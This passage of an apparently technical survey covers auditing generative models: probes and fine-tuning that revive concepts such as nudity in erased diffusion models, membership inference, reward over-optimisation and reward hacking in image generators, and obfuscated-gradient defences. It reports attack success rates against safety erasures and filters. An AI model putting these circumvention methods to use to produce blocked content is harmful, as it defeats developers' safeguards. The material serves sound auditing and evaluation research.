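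Results for the remaining methods depend on the probe. RECE looks robust under UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2%, but fails under textual inversion, at 58.2%. STEREO does well except when the original model has already carried out 10 steps, which raises the figure from 3.2% to 21.2%. Lu and colleagues also show one case where adding noise recovered a church after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed. They recommend using a range of probes.

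Some of these probes give the model a lot of help. Textual inversion was invented to teach models new things, so it might produce the concept even from a model that had never seen it. In completion, the original model may already have laid out the church, so the erased model only has to fill it in. Lu and colleagues also mask the middle of a picture and have the erased model fill the gap. Every method scored between 61.7% and 69.1% on this test, but the mask covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier scores the whole picture, which means that much of the evidence for the concept comes from the part the model didn't draw. Running the same probes on a model never trained on the concept would show how much of each score comes from the help.

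Further training can reveal differences between erased models that otherwise look alike. Polowczyk and colleagues inverted a few pictures of the erased concept, blended the resulting noise to make more examples, and trained a small add-on to the model. After this training, the share of test prompts for which nudity-erased models drew nudity rose from 20% to 68% for a model made with ESD and from 22% to 37% for one made with UCE. A third model, made with ScissorHands, stayed at 0%. Polowczyk and colleagues call forgetting short-term if this training quickly reverses it and long-term if it doesn't. The test is useful to a developer who worries about users retraining a released model. But a few pictures can also teach a model a face it has never seen, so fast learning doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was still there.

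### Changing only the starting noise

An auditor can avoid these problems by drawing starting noise at random, as any user would, and counting how often the concept appears. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* with 200 prompts about nudity. For each prompt, they generated one picture from a fixed starting noise, then 20 more from different random noise. A classifier judged the pictures.

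Among prompts that had passed the first test, the unwanted content appeared in 1% to 55% of the new pictures, depending on the erasure method. The figure was 7% for ESD and 55% for Forget-Me-Not, which had erased so little that 152 of its 200 prompts had failed the first test. The original model, with no erasure, passed the first test on 31 prompts, but then drew nudity in 70% of the new pictures for them. One clean picture is therefore very weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

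Testing ESD with one picture per prompt gave a fair estimate of its average failure rate, 14.0% compared with 12.75% for 20 pictures per prompt. But the single-picture test was poor at identifying which prompts fail. If both of ESD's multi-picture figures come from the same 20 pictures per prompt, the 28 prompts that failed at first failed about half the time afterwards, while the other 172 accounted for nearly half of all failures.

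Komaei Koma and colleagues trace these failures to training erased models on random starting noise. Much of that noise wouldn't produce the concept anyway, so many of the updates are wasted. They instead use a classifier to find the noise that still produces the concept and concentrate the training there. This reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 pictures, as judged by a different classifier.

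These counts estimate how often a user would see the concept, which an inversion audit can't do. Even if inversion found thousands of noise vectors that produce the concept, they could still make up almost none of the noise that the generator draws. However, sampling can miss very rare starting noise, as Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't cover prompts outside the test.

### Finding out what was erased

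These audits all assume that the auditor knows which concept to look for, but a developer may not publish the list of erased concepts. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, asked whether someone with both the original and the erased model could identify them. The obvious method is to generate pictures of many candidate concepts with both models and see which ones changed most.

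Deng and colleagues tested whether a program could identify erased concepts by comparing pictures. They used 1,000 candidate names and four erasure methods, and told the program how many concepts to find. When the developer had erased one concept, the program identified it in 76% to 92% of models. When the developer had erased five, the program found only 16% to 52% of them. Deng and colleagues point out that erasure also changes pictures of other concepts, so a large change doesn't necessarily mean that the concept was a target.

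Their own method, TRACER, compares the weights and generates no pictures. It subtracts the original weights from the edited ones and finds which inputs the changes affect most. It then picks the candidate word whose internal representation best accounts for the changes, then the one that best accounts for what is left, and so on. In the same test, it found every erased concept. That gives an auditor a list of concepts to test, but the weight changes show only what the developer tried to erase, and the model may still be able to draw all of it.

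## Using loss to tell whether an item was in the training data

Audits of erased models look for a whole concept, whereas membership inference uses a model's behaviour to try to tell whether one particular item, such as a photograph or document, was in its training data. This matters to copyright owners, to researchers who suspect that a language model was trained on a test's answers, and to patients whose presence in a hospital dataset would reveal something about their health. Researchers call items in the training data members and all other items non-members.

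In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions on its training data differ from its predictions on other data. They found that classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable to this attack.

A simpler test needs only the loss. Training usually lowers the loss more on the training examples than on new ones, so the tester guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed such attacks as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker gets an item from the training set or a fresh one from the same source, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is the share of members the attacker calls members minus the share of fresh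 items the attacker calls members. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Suppose that the loss $\ell$ always lies between 0 and $B$, and that the attacker says "member" with probability $1-\ell/B$. The advantage is then

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]}{B}$$

so it is proportional to the gap between the average losses on new and training items, which is the usual measure of overfitting. With average losses of 0.30 and 0.25 and $B = 1$, the advantage is 0.05. Yeom and colleagues show that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible but isn't necessary, because someone who tampers with the training can make a model reveal its members while barely overfitting. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single item can affect the model, caps the advantage at $e^{\epsilon}-1$, where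 a smaller $\epsilon$ means a stricter limit. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the cap is about 0.105.

### Easy items and reference models

The advantage is an average over many items. For a single item, the threshold has the same problem as the rewards that favoured plain pictures, because an easy item has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Suppose an unseen weather report has a loss of 2.0 per token and an unseen poem has a loss of 4.0, and training on the poem lowers its loss to 3.9. Any threshold high enough to flag the poem as training data will also wrongly flag the weather report.

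The standard remedy is a reference model, a similar model that didn't train on the item. The tester computes

$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x)$$

which is high when the target model predicts the item better than the reference does. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels. The ideal reference would be the same model trained in the same way on everything except the item in question, but outsiders almost never have one.

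Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to building one. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its training data and the order in which the data was used. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training, replacing some of the text with their own documents. To choose these documents, they paired candidates of similar source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. As the reference, they used the institute's released model, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

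The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw one document once and the other never. Seeing a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The table shows how well a tester could use this difference to identify training data. Here, concordance (AUC in these papers) is how often a member outscores a non-member. The last column gives the number of matched pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model trained on a collection.

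| Reference model | Concordance | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | not given |
| Released checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same recipe, data and order | 0.767 | 13 |

When items in and out of the training data are matched for difficulty, plain loss distinguishes them barely better than chance. Using a good reference model recovers much more of the evidence, even if that model was trained on the data in a different order. However, the reference model used here had exactly the same data mixture, which an outsider would have to reconstruct.

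Even the best reference doesn't isolate the effect of one document. The inserted text included many arXiv papers, and the model's loss also fell on arXiv papers it had never seen, by about 0.042 per token. That is nearly twice the 0.023 drop that came from having the paper itself in the training data. A tester without unseen papers for comparison could easily mistake "the model saw papers like this" for "the model saw this paper". Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar problem in earlier attacks, which often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They describe an auditor who takes such a result to court, where the accused company only has to show how often the test is wrong about similar items.

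### When the result is an accusation

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a test can support an accusation. If half of the items are members, a test that flags 70% of members and 30% of non-members is right 70% of the time, but 30% of the accusations based on it are false. On the same items, a test that flags 10% of members and no non-members is right only 55% of the time, but every accusation based on it is correct. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged), often 1%.

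By this measure, Banaei and colleagues' test is weak. With the best reference and one cut-off for all documents, it flagged only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a concordance of 0.767 would correspond to flagging about 10%. The unseen arXiv papers probably account for some of the shortfall, because they score so high that they largely set the cut-off that members from other sources must also pass. With a separate cut-off for each source, the average rate rose to 16.5%. The rate was 52.0% for posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers. With a single cut-off, dividing each score by an estimate of its sampling error raised the rate to 8.8%.

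When members are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can mean that most flagged documents are non-members. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 are members. At the rates above, the test would flag about eight members and 998 non-members, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be non-members. If half of the 100,000 documents were members, that share would be 21%.

Membership is easier to detect for a collection of items than for a single item. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members, the members scored higher 99% of the time. But the non-members still need to come from the same source as the members, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of the model having trained on similar documents.

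### Tests on image models

For diffusion models, the obvious score is the denoising loss. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecMI, one of the first tests based on this loss. On Stable Diffusion, SecMI reached a concordance of 0.701 and flagged 18.6% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) used the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, a metric that later work on image models adopted.

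Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, argue that the early evaluations were too easy. Many of them used models trained for hundreds of passes over 50,000 images or fewer, whereas a model such as Stable Diffusion sees most of its images about once. Others took the members from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and the non-members from MS-COCO, a separate set of captioned photographs, so a score could do well by separating the two collections.

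Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, includes that comparison and three others in which the collections differ little or not at all. The table gives the range for three loss-based tests, including SecMI, using 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members each time.

| Model | Members / non-members | Concordance | Members flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / MS-COCO | 0.59–0.76 | 21–31% |
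| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / LAION | 0.51–0.54 | 1.3–1.6% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / MS-COCO | 0.50–0.52 | 0.9–1.2% |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru / HakuBooru | 0.50–0.51 | 0.8–1.2% |

The first two rows use the same model and tests, and only the images differ. When the non-members also came from LAION, almost all the apparent success disappeared. Liang and You add that the loss varies with the noise drawn, and that this variation may be larger than the effect of having seen an image once.

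An ordinary image classifier, trained to separate members from non-members without using the diffusion model, flagged 90% of new LAION images and 12% of new MS-COCO images as members. Even in the LAION-only comparison, it flagged 46% of members and 39% of non-members, so a small difference between the two sets probably remains.

A cut-off can fail on new images too. Another test in CopyMark uses a classifier trained on the diffusion model's gradients. The classifier separated members from non-members perfectly on the images used to tune it, but in the LAION-only comparison it flagged 27% of new non-members along with 70% of new members. An auditor who had set the cut-off for a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged 27 times as many non-members as expected.

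Researchers have reported better results with newer tests. In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) work out what the best possible denoiser for a finite training set would predict. They derive a score that combines how accurately the model reconstructs an image with how crowded the training images are around it. They report flagging up to three times as many members as earlier attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, with as few as two queries to the model. Their datasets include CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which researchers have often trained models for hundreds of passes, so the gain may not carry over to a model trained on each image only once. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which members and non-members come from the same distribution and the tester has no access to the model's internals. Its test alters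 both the prompt and the image and examines how the model denoises the result.

### Tests on language models

Research on language models went through a similar correction. Several benchmarks used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages about events after 2023 as non-members, which a program can often separate by looking for dates. Reported concordances on these flawed benchmarks were around 0.8. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that classifiers with no access to the language model outperformed the best published attacks on such benchmarks. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared training text with held-out text from the same seven collections, and the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

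Those attacks were cheap ones without reference models, so they left open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). It trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that every text is in the training data of some models and missing from that of others. The score compares how probable the target model's loss on a text would be in each case:

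$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\big(\ell(x) \mid \text{trained with } x\big)}{p\big(\ell(x) \mid \text{trained without } x\big)}$$

This corrects for how hard each text is and for how much its loss varies from one training run to another.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. When they trained each model for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the concordance was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on one model, 713 were members and 287 were not. Chance would give about 500 members, since half of the pool were members.

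Repetition makes detection much easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it, the concordance rose from 0.620 to 0.744. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the share of arXiv papers flagged at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because the groups with repeats had only about 100 pairs each. A document's effect also fades as training continues. Documents inserted during the first sixth of the training run had lost at least 79% of their effect by the end.

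In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on the 1B version of OLMo 2 and on larger versions. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, so that a classifier using only word counts did no better than chance. The attacks that needed no labelled examples had an average concordance of 0.58. The best of these, at 0.68, was one of the oldest and simplest. It divides a text's loss by the text's compressed size, much as Serrà and colleagues used compressed size to correct likelihoods for images.

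That seems to conflict with Banaei and colleagues, who got 0.517 from the same correction. But they matched the difficulty of the documents directly and inserted each one only once, while some of Shi and colleagues' members appeared in the training data six or nine times. The type of text also matters a great deal. Among the more effective attacks, the average concordance was 0.86 for purpose-written maths problems and 0.59 for everything else. The number of exact copies doesn't explain this difference, though reworded versions of the same problems might.

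Shi and colleagues also replaced their matched members with randomly chosen ones, which changed individual results by as much as 0.42. On a collection of maths web pages, the plain-loss attack's result rose by 0.29 and the compression-based attack's fell by 0.31. So a mismatched benchmark can make a useless test look good, or hide the fact that a test works.

### Detecting copied images and text

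A model can show signs of having seen an item even when it is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 training items that LiRA had correctly flagged, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the passage, or roughly one success in 100,000 tries.

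Memorisation in the stronger sense, where a prompt makes an image model produce a near copy of a training picture, has its own warning signs. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) measures how much the prompt changes the model's noise predictions while it is generating:

$$m = \text{average over steps of } \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\rVert$$

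An ordinary prompt is compatible with many pictures, so much of the model's prediction depends on the starting noise. A prompt tied to one memorised picture steers generation towards that picture from any starting noise, so it changes the prediction by an unusually large amount. The paper reports high precision even with few generated pictures per prompt and few generation steps. The method can also show which words of the prompt contribute most to the change.

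The tester needs no copy of the training image for this, and $m$ isn't a loss, because the true noise doesn't appear in it. Its relation to the conditional improvement is easy to work out. Write $a$ for the true noise minus the unprompted prediction, and $\delta$ for the change that the prompt makes. At one noise level, the improvement is

$$\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert a-\delta\rVert^2 = 2\,a\cdot\delta - \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

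The memorisation signal is just the size of $\delta$, but the improvement also depends on its direction, so a prompt can change the predictions a lot while making them worse for a particular picture.

Because $m$ covers the whole image, it could miss a copy that fills only a small part. If a memorised logo takes up 5% of the latent and triples the change there, the overall signal rises by only 18%, compared with 200% if the whole picture were a copy. Ordinary prompts may well differ from each other by more than 18%. A low signal, like a failed prompt search, is also no evidence about prompts that the tester didn't try.

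*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) uses a different signal, the weights that determine how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In the last steps of generation, these weights were spread more widely for memorised pictures than for others. Both signals help choose which pictures to inspect, but confirming a copy still requires comparing the output with the training image.

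### Proof and random canaries

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better scores won't turn membership inference into proof. To convince a judge, the owner of a document has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate for that document, meaning it would rarely flag the document on a model trained without it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times, which outsiders can't do because they don't know the full training data or the exact procedure.

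Testing other unseen documents on the existing model can give the wrong false-positive rate for a particular document. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without that document give it a loss of 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half, while every other unseen document always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other documents, which suggests a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for that document is 50%.

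Other ways to estimate the rate have problems too. Documents written after the model's training data was collected differ from earlier ones in topic and style. Documents from just before and just after that date are more alike, but then the test covers only a narrow period, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier. Some researchers propose comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling chooses her hero's name at random and gets "Harry Potter" rather than "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles all use the name.

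They propose a sound alternative, which is to plant a canary, a random string inserted into a document before publication. The owner draws one string from a list $\mathcal{X}$, publishes it, and keeps the rest unpublished. Once the model is out, the owner computes its loss on every string in the list and claims that the developer used the document only if the published string is among the $k$ lowest. If the model never trained on that string, and nothing else in its training data depended on the choice, the published string is equally likely to be any of those on the list. At most $k$ of them can rank in the first $k$ places, so

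$$\text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

With 1,000 strings and $k = 10$, the rate is at most 1%, whatever the model and however the developer trained it. Some strings are easier to predict than others, but the published one was drawn at random, so it is no more likely than any other to be an easy one. The test therefore doesn't require a reference model or a matched set of non-members.

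The string has to be meaningless, and preferably hidden from human readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. This method can't help with anything already online. Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence: a statistical watermark that the owner adds to the text before publishing it, and a long passage that the model reproduces word for word.

A canary test can also easily miss that the data was used in training. A developer might strip hidden text out of web pages, and Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that a string seen only once may affect the model too little to rank near the top. Repeating the same string across many pages should make it easier to detect without raising the false-positive rate above $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.

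## Strong search, and how to check a score

A search tries many candidates and keeps those with the best scores. The more it tries, the higher the best score, but a candidate can score highly because of something the tester doesn't care about. A score that ranks ordinary candidates fairly well may therefore be unreliable for the candidates a long search selects.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose that a tester generates $n$ pictures from one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $S$ be the score and $G$ the quality the tester wants, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the simplest model, both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, so that

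$$G = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is a bell-curve variable unrelated to the score. Choosing by $S$ leaves the average of $Z$ at zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore $\rho\,a_n$, where $a_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

With a correlation of 0.3, which in this model means a concordance of about 0.60, the winner is on average 0.46 standard deviations better than a random picture when $n$ is 10 and 0.97 better when $n$ is 1,000. If the score also has a correlation of 0.75 with how plain a picture is, then by the same formula the winner is on average 1.15 standard deviations plainer than a random picture when $n$ is 10 and 2.43 plainer when $n$ is 1,000. A typical winner out of 1,000 is better than about 83% of pictures and plainer than about 99% of them.

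In this model, more search never lowers the quality as long as the correlation is positive. With real scores it can, because a correlation measured on ordinary pictures needn't hold for the few extreme ones. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is blank, with a quality of −3 and a score of 6, which is higher than any ordinary picture's. These blanks lower the overall correlation only from 0.30 to 0.28. A test on 100 random pictures would miss them about 90% of the time, but a long search would probably find one.

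| Pictures tried | Average gain without blanks | Chance that a blank wins | Average gain with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 3% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 63% | −1.54 |

### Over-optimisation in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. They studied reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one a person would prefer. Collecting enough human choices would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then selected replies by the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

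The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, they fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selection moves the replies from the model's ordinary output. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at 30 replies, for example, it would be gone at about 46,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

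They also explain why the simple model above can't account for the fall. If the proxy's error were bell-curve noise, independent of the gold score, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. They think the proxy fails on replies unlike those it learned from. For example, it may have learned that longer replies are better, which is true only up to some length.

The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between it and people. The two models may also share some faults. For both reasons, the real problem could be worse than measured.

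Over-optimisation also occurs when the score comes from a model's own probabilities, as in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the outside measure and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also described these methods well. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

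More training data helps a learned score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, point out that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, so a proxy can do no better than find the best of those. If the true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the search may use and $p$ is the chance that a given reply suits a new prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this ceiling, and doubling the ceiling would take roughly the fourth power of the data. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest gold score grew about as predicted, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as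 well as its square root. This limit concerns scores learned from comparisons. A denoising loss doesn't learn from comparisons at all, so collecting more of them wouldn't improve it.

Image generators also over-optimise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a training run in which the human-preference score HPSv2 kept rising while the pictures collapsed into over-saturated colours at around step 160. The paper partly attributes this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies tiny differences in score. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore, which wasn't used in training, rose together at first. Later PickScore stalled or fell, and the generator sometimes added unrequested people or drifted towards an anime style. Lee and colleagues' run on self-confidence failed in a similar way, producing increasingly plain pictures.

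The strength of a search depends on its method as well as the number of candidates. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that adjust the starting noise by following the gradient of a reward. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was an aesthetic score, one such method made a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness, it made almost black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. The paper argues that best-of-$n$ is less prone to this because it only chooses among pictures the model would draw anyway, whereas a gradient search can reach pictures the model would hardly ever draw.

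Zhai and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising pictures that differ too much from the model's ordinary output. Their method had a lower average aesthetic score than the one it replaced, but people preferred its pictures in 80.3% of direct comparisons. But a penalty doesn't always improve the trade-off. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early halts training before the collapse without fixing its cause.

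### When the loss stops being informative

Over-optimisation makes a search look more successful than it is. A defence can cause the opposite error by making the loss useless for finding a behaviour that the model still has. This may partly explain the low success rates of some prompt searches on erased models.

Researchers on image classifiers met this problem first. An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh.

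Some of these defences passed the picture through a step that has no useful gradient. The attack ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if the step were a smoother function. Other defences added randomness, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others ran a network many times in a row, which can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or become extremely large, so the attack rewrote the problem to avoid the long chain of calculations.

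Generating an image also takes a long chain of network runs, which is one reason to search with the denoising loss at single noise levels. But a safety filter can make that loss flat. For example, if a filter replaces every prompt it flags with the empty prompt, all the flagged prompts get the same loss, and the search has no way to rank them by how close they are to passing the filter. A search that compares losses without using gradients, as ReLAPSe does, can still work when the gradient is useless, but not when the loss is flat.

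Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a gradient has become useless:

- An attack that takes a single step beats one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with access.
- An attack that may change the picture as much as it likes still sometimes fails.
- Random tries find adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

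Most of these have a counterpart in prompt search. For example, random words may work better than the loss-guided search, or longer prompts and more steps may not help even though other methods still revive the concept.

Finding none of these signs doesn't prove that the gradient works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic et al., 2022) warns that other researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it doesn't cover every case. If the tester already has a prompt that revives the concept, from another attack or a user's report, computing its loss is a more direct test. If that loss is no lower than the loss for prompts that don't work, searching for lower loss is unlikely to find more prompts like that one.

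### Checking the ranking before and after the search

A tester can first check whether the score agrees with an external judge on the candidates that the search will compare. If these are pictures generated from one prompt, the tester has the judge rate a group of them and computes the concordance within that group. If they are prompts scored on a reference image, the tester generates several pictures from each prompt and checks whether prompts with better scores show the concept more often. Mixing easy and hard prompts or images in one calculation can make the agreement look better or worse than it is within each search.

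Estimating a score's concordance takes many examples. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect pictures from one prompt, a score whose true concordance is 0.60 could easily measure anywhere from 0.49 to 0.71, so the tester couldn't rule out that it ranks at random. With 400 of each, the range narrows to 0.56–0.64.

The tester should then repeat the check on what the search produces, because agreement on random candidates is weak evidence of agreement on extreme ones. Some drop in correlation is normal and doesn't prove over-optimisation. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.30 over all pictures falls to 0.13 among the top tenth by score, because their scores are so similar. Checking whether the judge's success rate keeps rising as the search continues is more useful.

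For best-of-$n$, the tester can estimate that whole curve from one batch. Generate $N$ pictures and sort them from the lowest score to the highest, and let $y_{(i)}$ be 1 if the judge accepts the picture in position $i$ and 0 if not. The average result of picking the best of $n$, over every possible subset of that size, is

$$\hat R_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; y_{(i)}$$

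The fraction is the share of subsets in which picture $i$ has the highest score. If four pictures, ordered from lowest to highest score, have results 0, 1, 1 and 0, the estimated success rate is 50% for one picture, 50% for the best of two, 25% for the best of three and 0% for the best of four. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. estimate their curves by averaging over subsets this way.

In a step-by-step search, the tester can save candidates at regular intervals and judge them all at the end. The tester should set aside some cases for measuring the final success rate, because using the same cases to choose the stopping point would bias that rate upwards.

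### Three controls

Even if the score agrees with the judge, it may be responding to something that happens to accompany the concept rather than to the concept itself. Scoring the reference image with a mismatched prompt, and an unrelated image with the winning prompt, helps to detect this. In this invented example, the reference image shows a chapel in a field, and the figures show how much each prompt reduces the denoising error compared with the empty prompt.

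| Prompt | Chapel in a field | Similar field, no chapel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search, A | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.1 points |
| Found by search, B | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5 points |
| Mismatched, about a kitchen | −0.5% | −0.6% | 0.1 points |

Prompt A scores better on the chapel picture but helps almost as much on the picture without the chapel, so prompt B is worth examining more closely. The unrelated image should resemble the reference in everything except the concept, because comparing a chapel with a fish would not test whether the background affects the score. Comparing two pictures also takes more noise draws than comparing two prompts on one picture.

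The third control is to run the same test on the original model, before erasure. If a search produces churches in 55% of cases on the erased model and only 60% on the original, the erasure has done little and the search is weak.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, tested models on the 200 prompts in a public collection that were most strongly associated with nudity, using a classifier to check one picture per prompt. The untouched model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced nudity for only 50% of the prompts. The model erased with ESD produced it for 46%, which is almost the same, though without the untouched model's result it might look like a partial success. The model erased with UCE produced it for 6%, a large reduction, at least for prompts that nobody had altered to get round the erasure.

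### A judge from outside the search

The final success rate should come from a judge that didn't guide the search, because the search may have exploited the guiding judge's mistakes. Komaei Koma and colleagues use a language model to rewrite and improve prompts over several rounds. One nudity detector, NudeNet, guides the search, and another, OpenNSFW2, decides whether the final picture shows nudity. Measured with OpenNSFW2, their search succeeded on an average of 97.8% of prompts across five erasure methods, which is stronger evidence than the same figure from NudeNet would be. They also use different image classifiers for the search and the final verdict in a smaller test with golf balls.

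Two detectors with different names may make the same mistakes, since they may have been trained on similar pictures. It helps to check a score against one that measures something else. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides common rewards into those that measure beauty or human preference and those that measure whether a picture matches its prompt. An object detector of the second kind could catch the missing fly in the example from *MIRA*, whereas another beauty score might rate the picture just as highly.

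People should then review a sample of the results, including some that the judge rejected. Reviewing only the accepted ones can reveal false alarms but not successes that the judge missed. The reviewers shouldn't know which attack or model produced each picture, or what score it received.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

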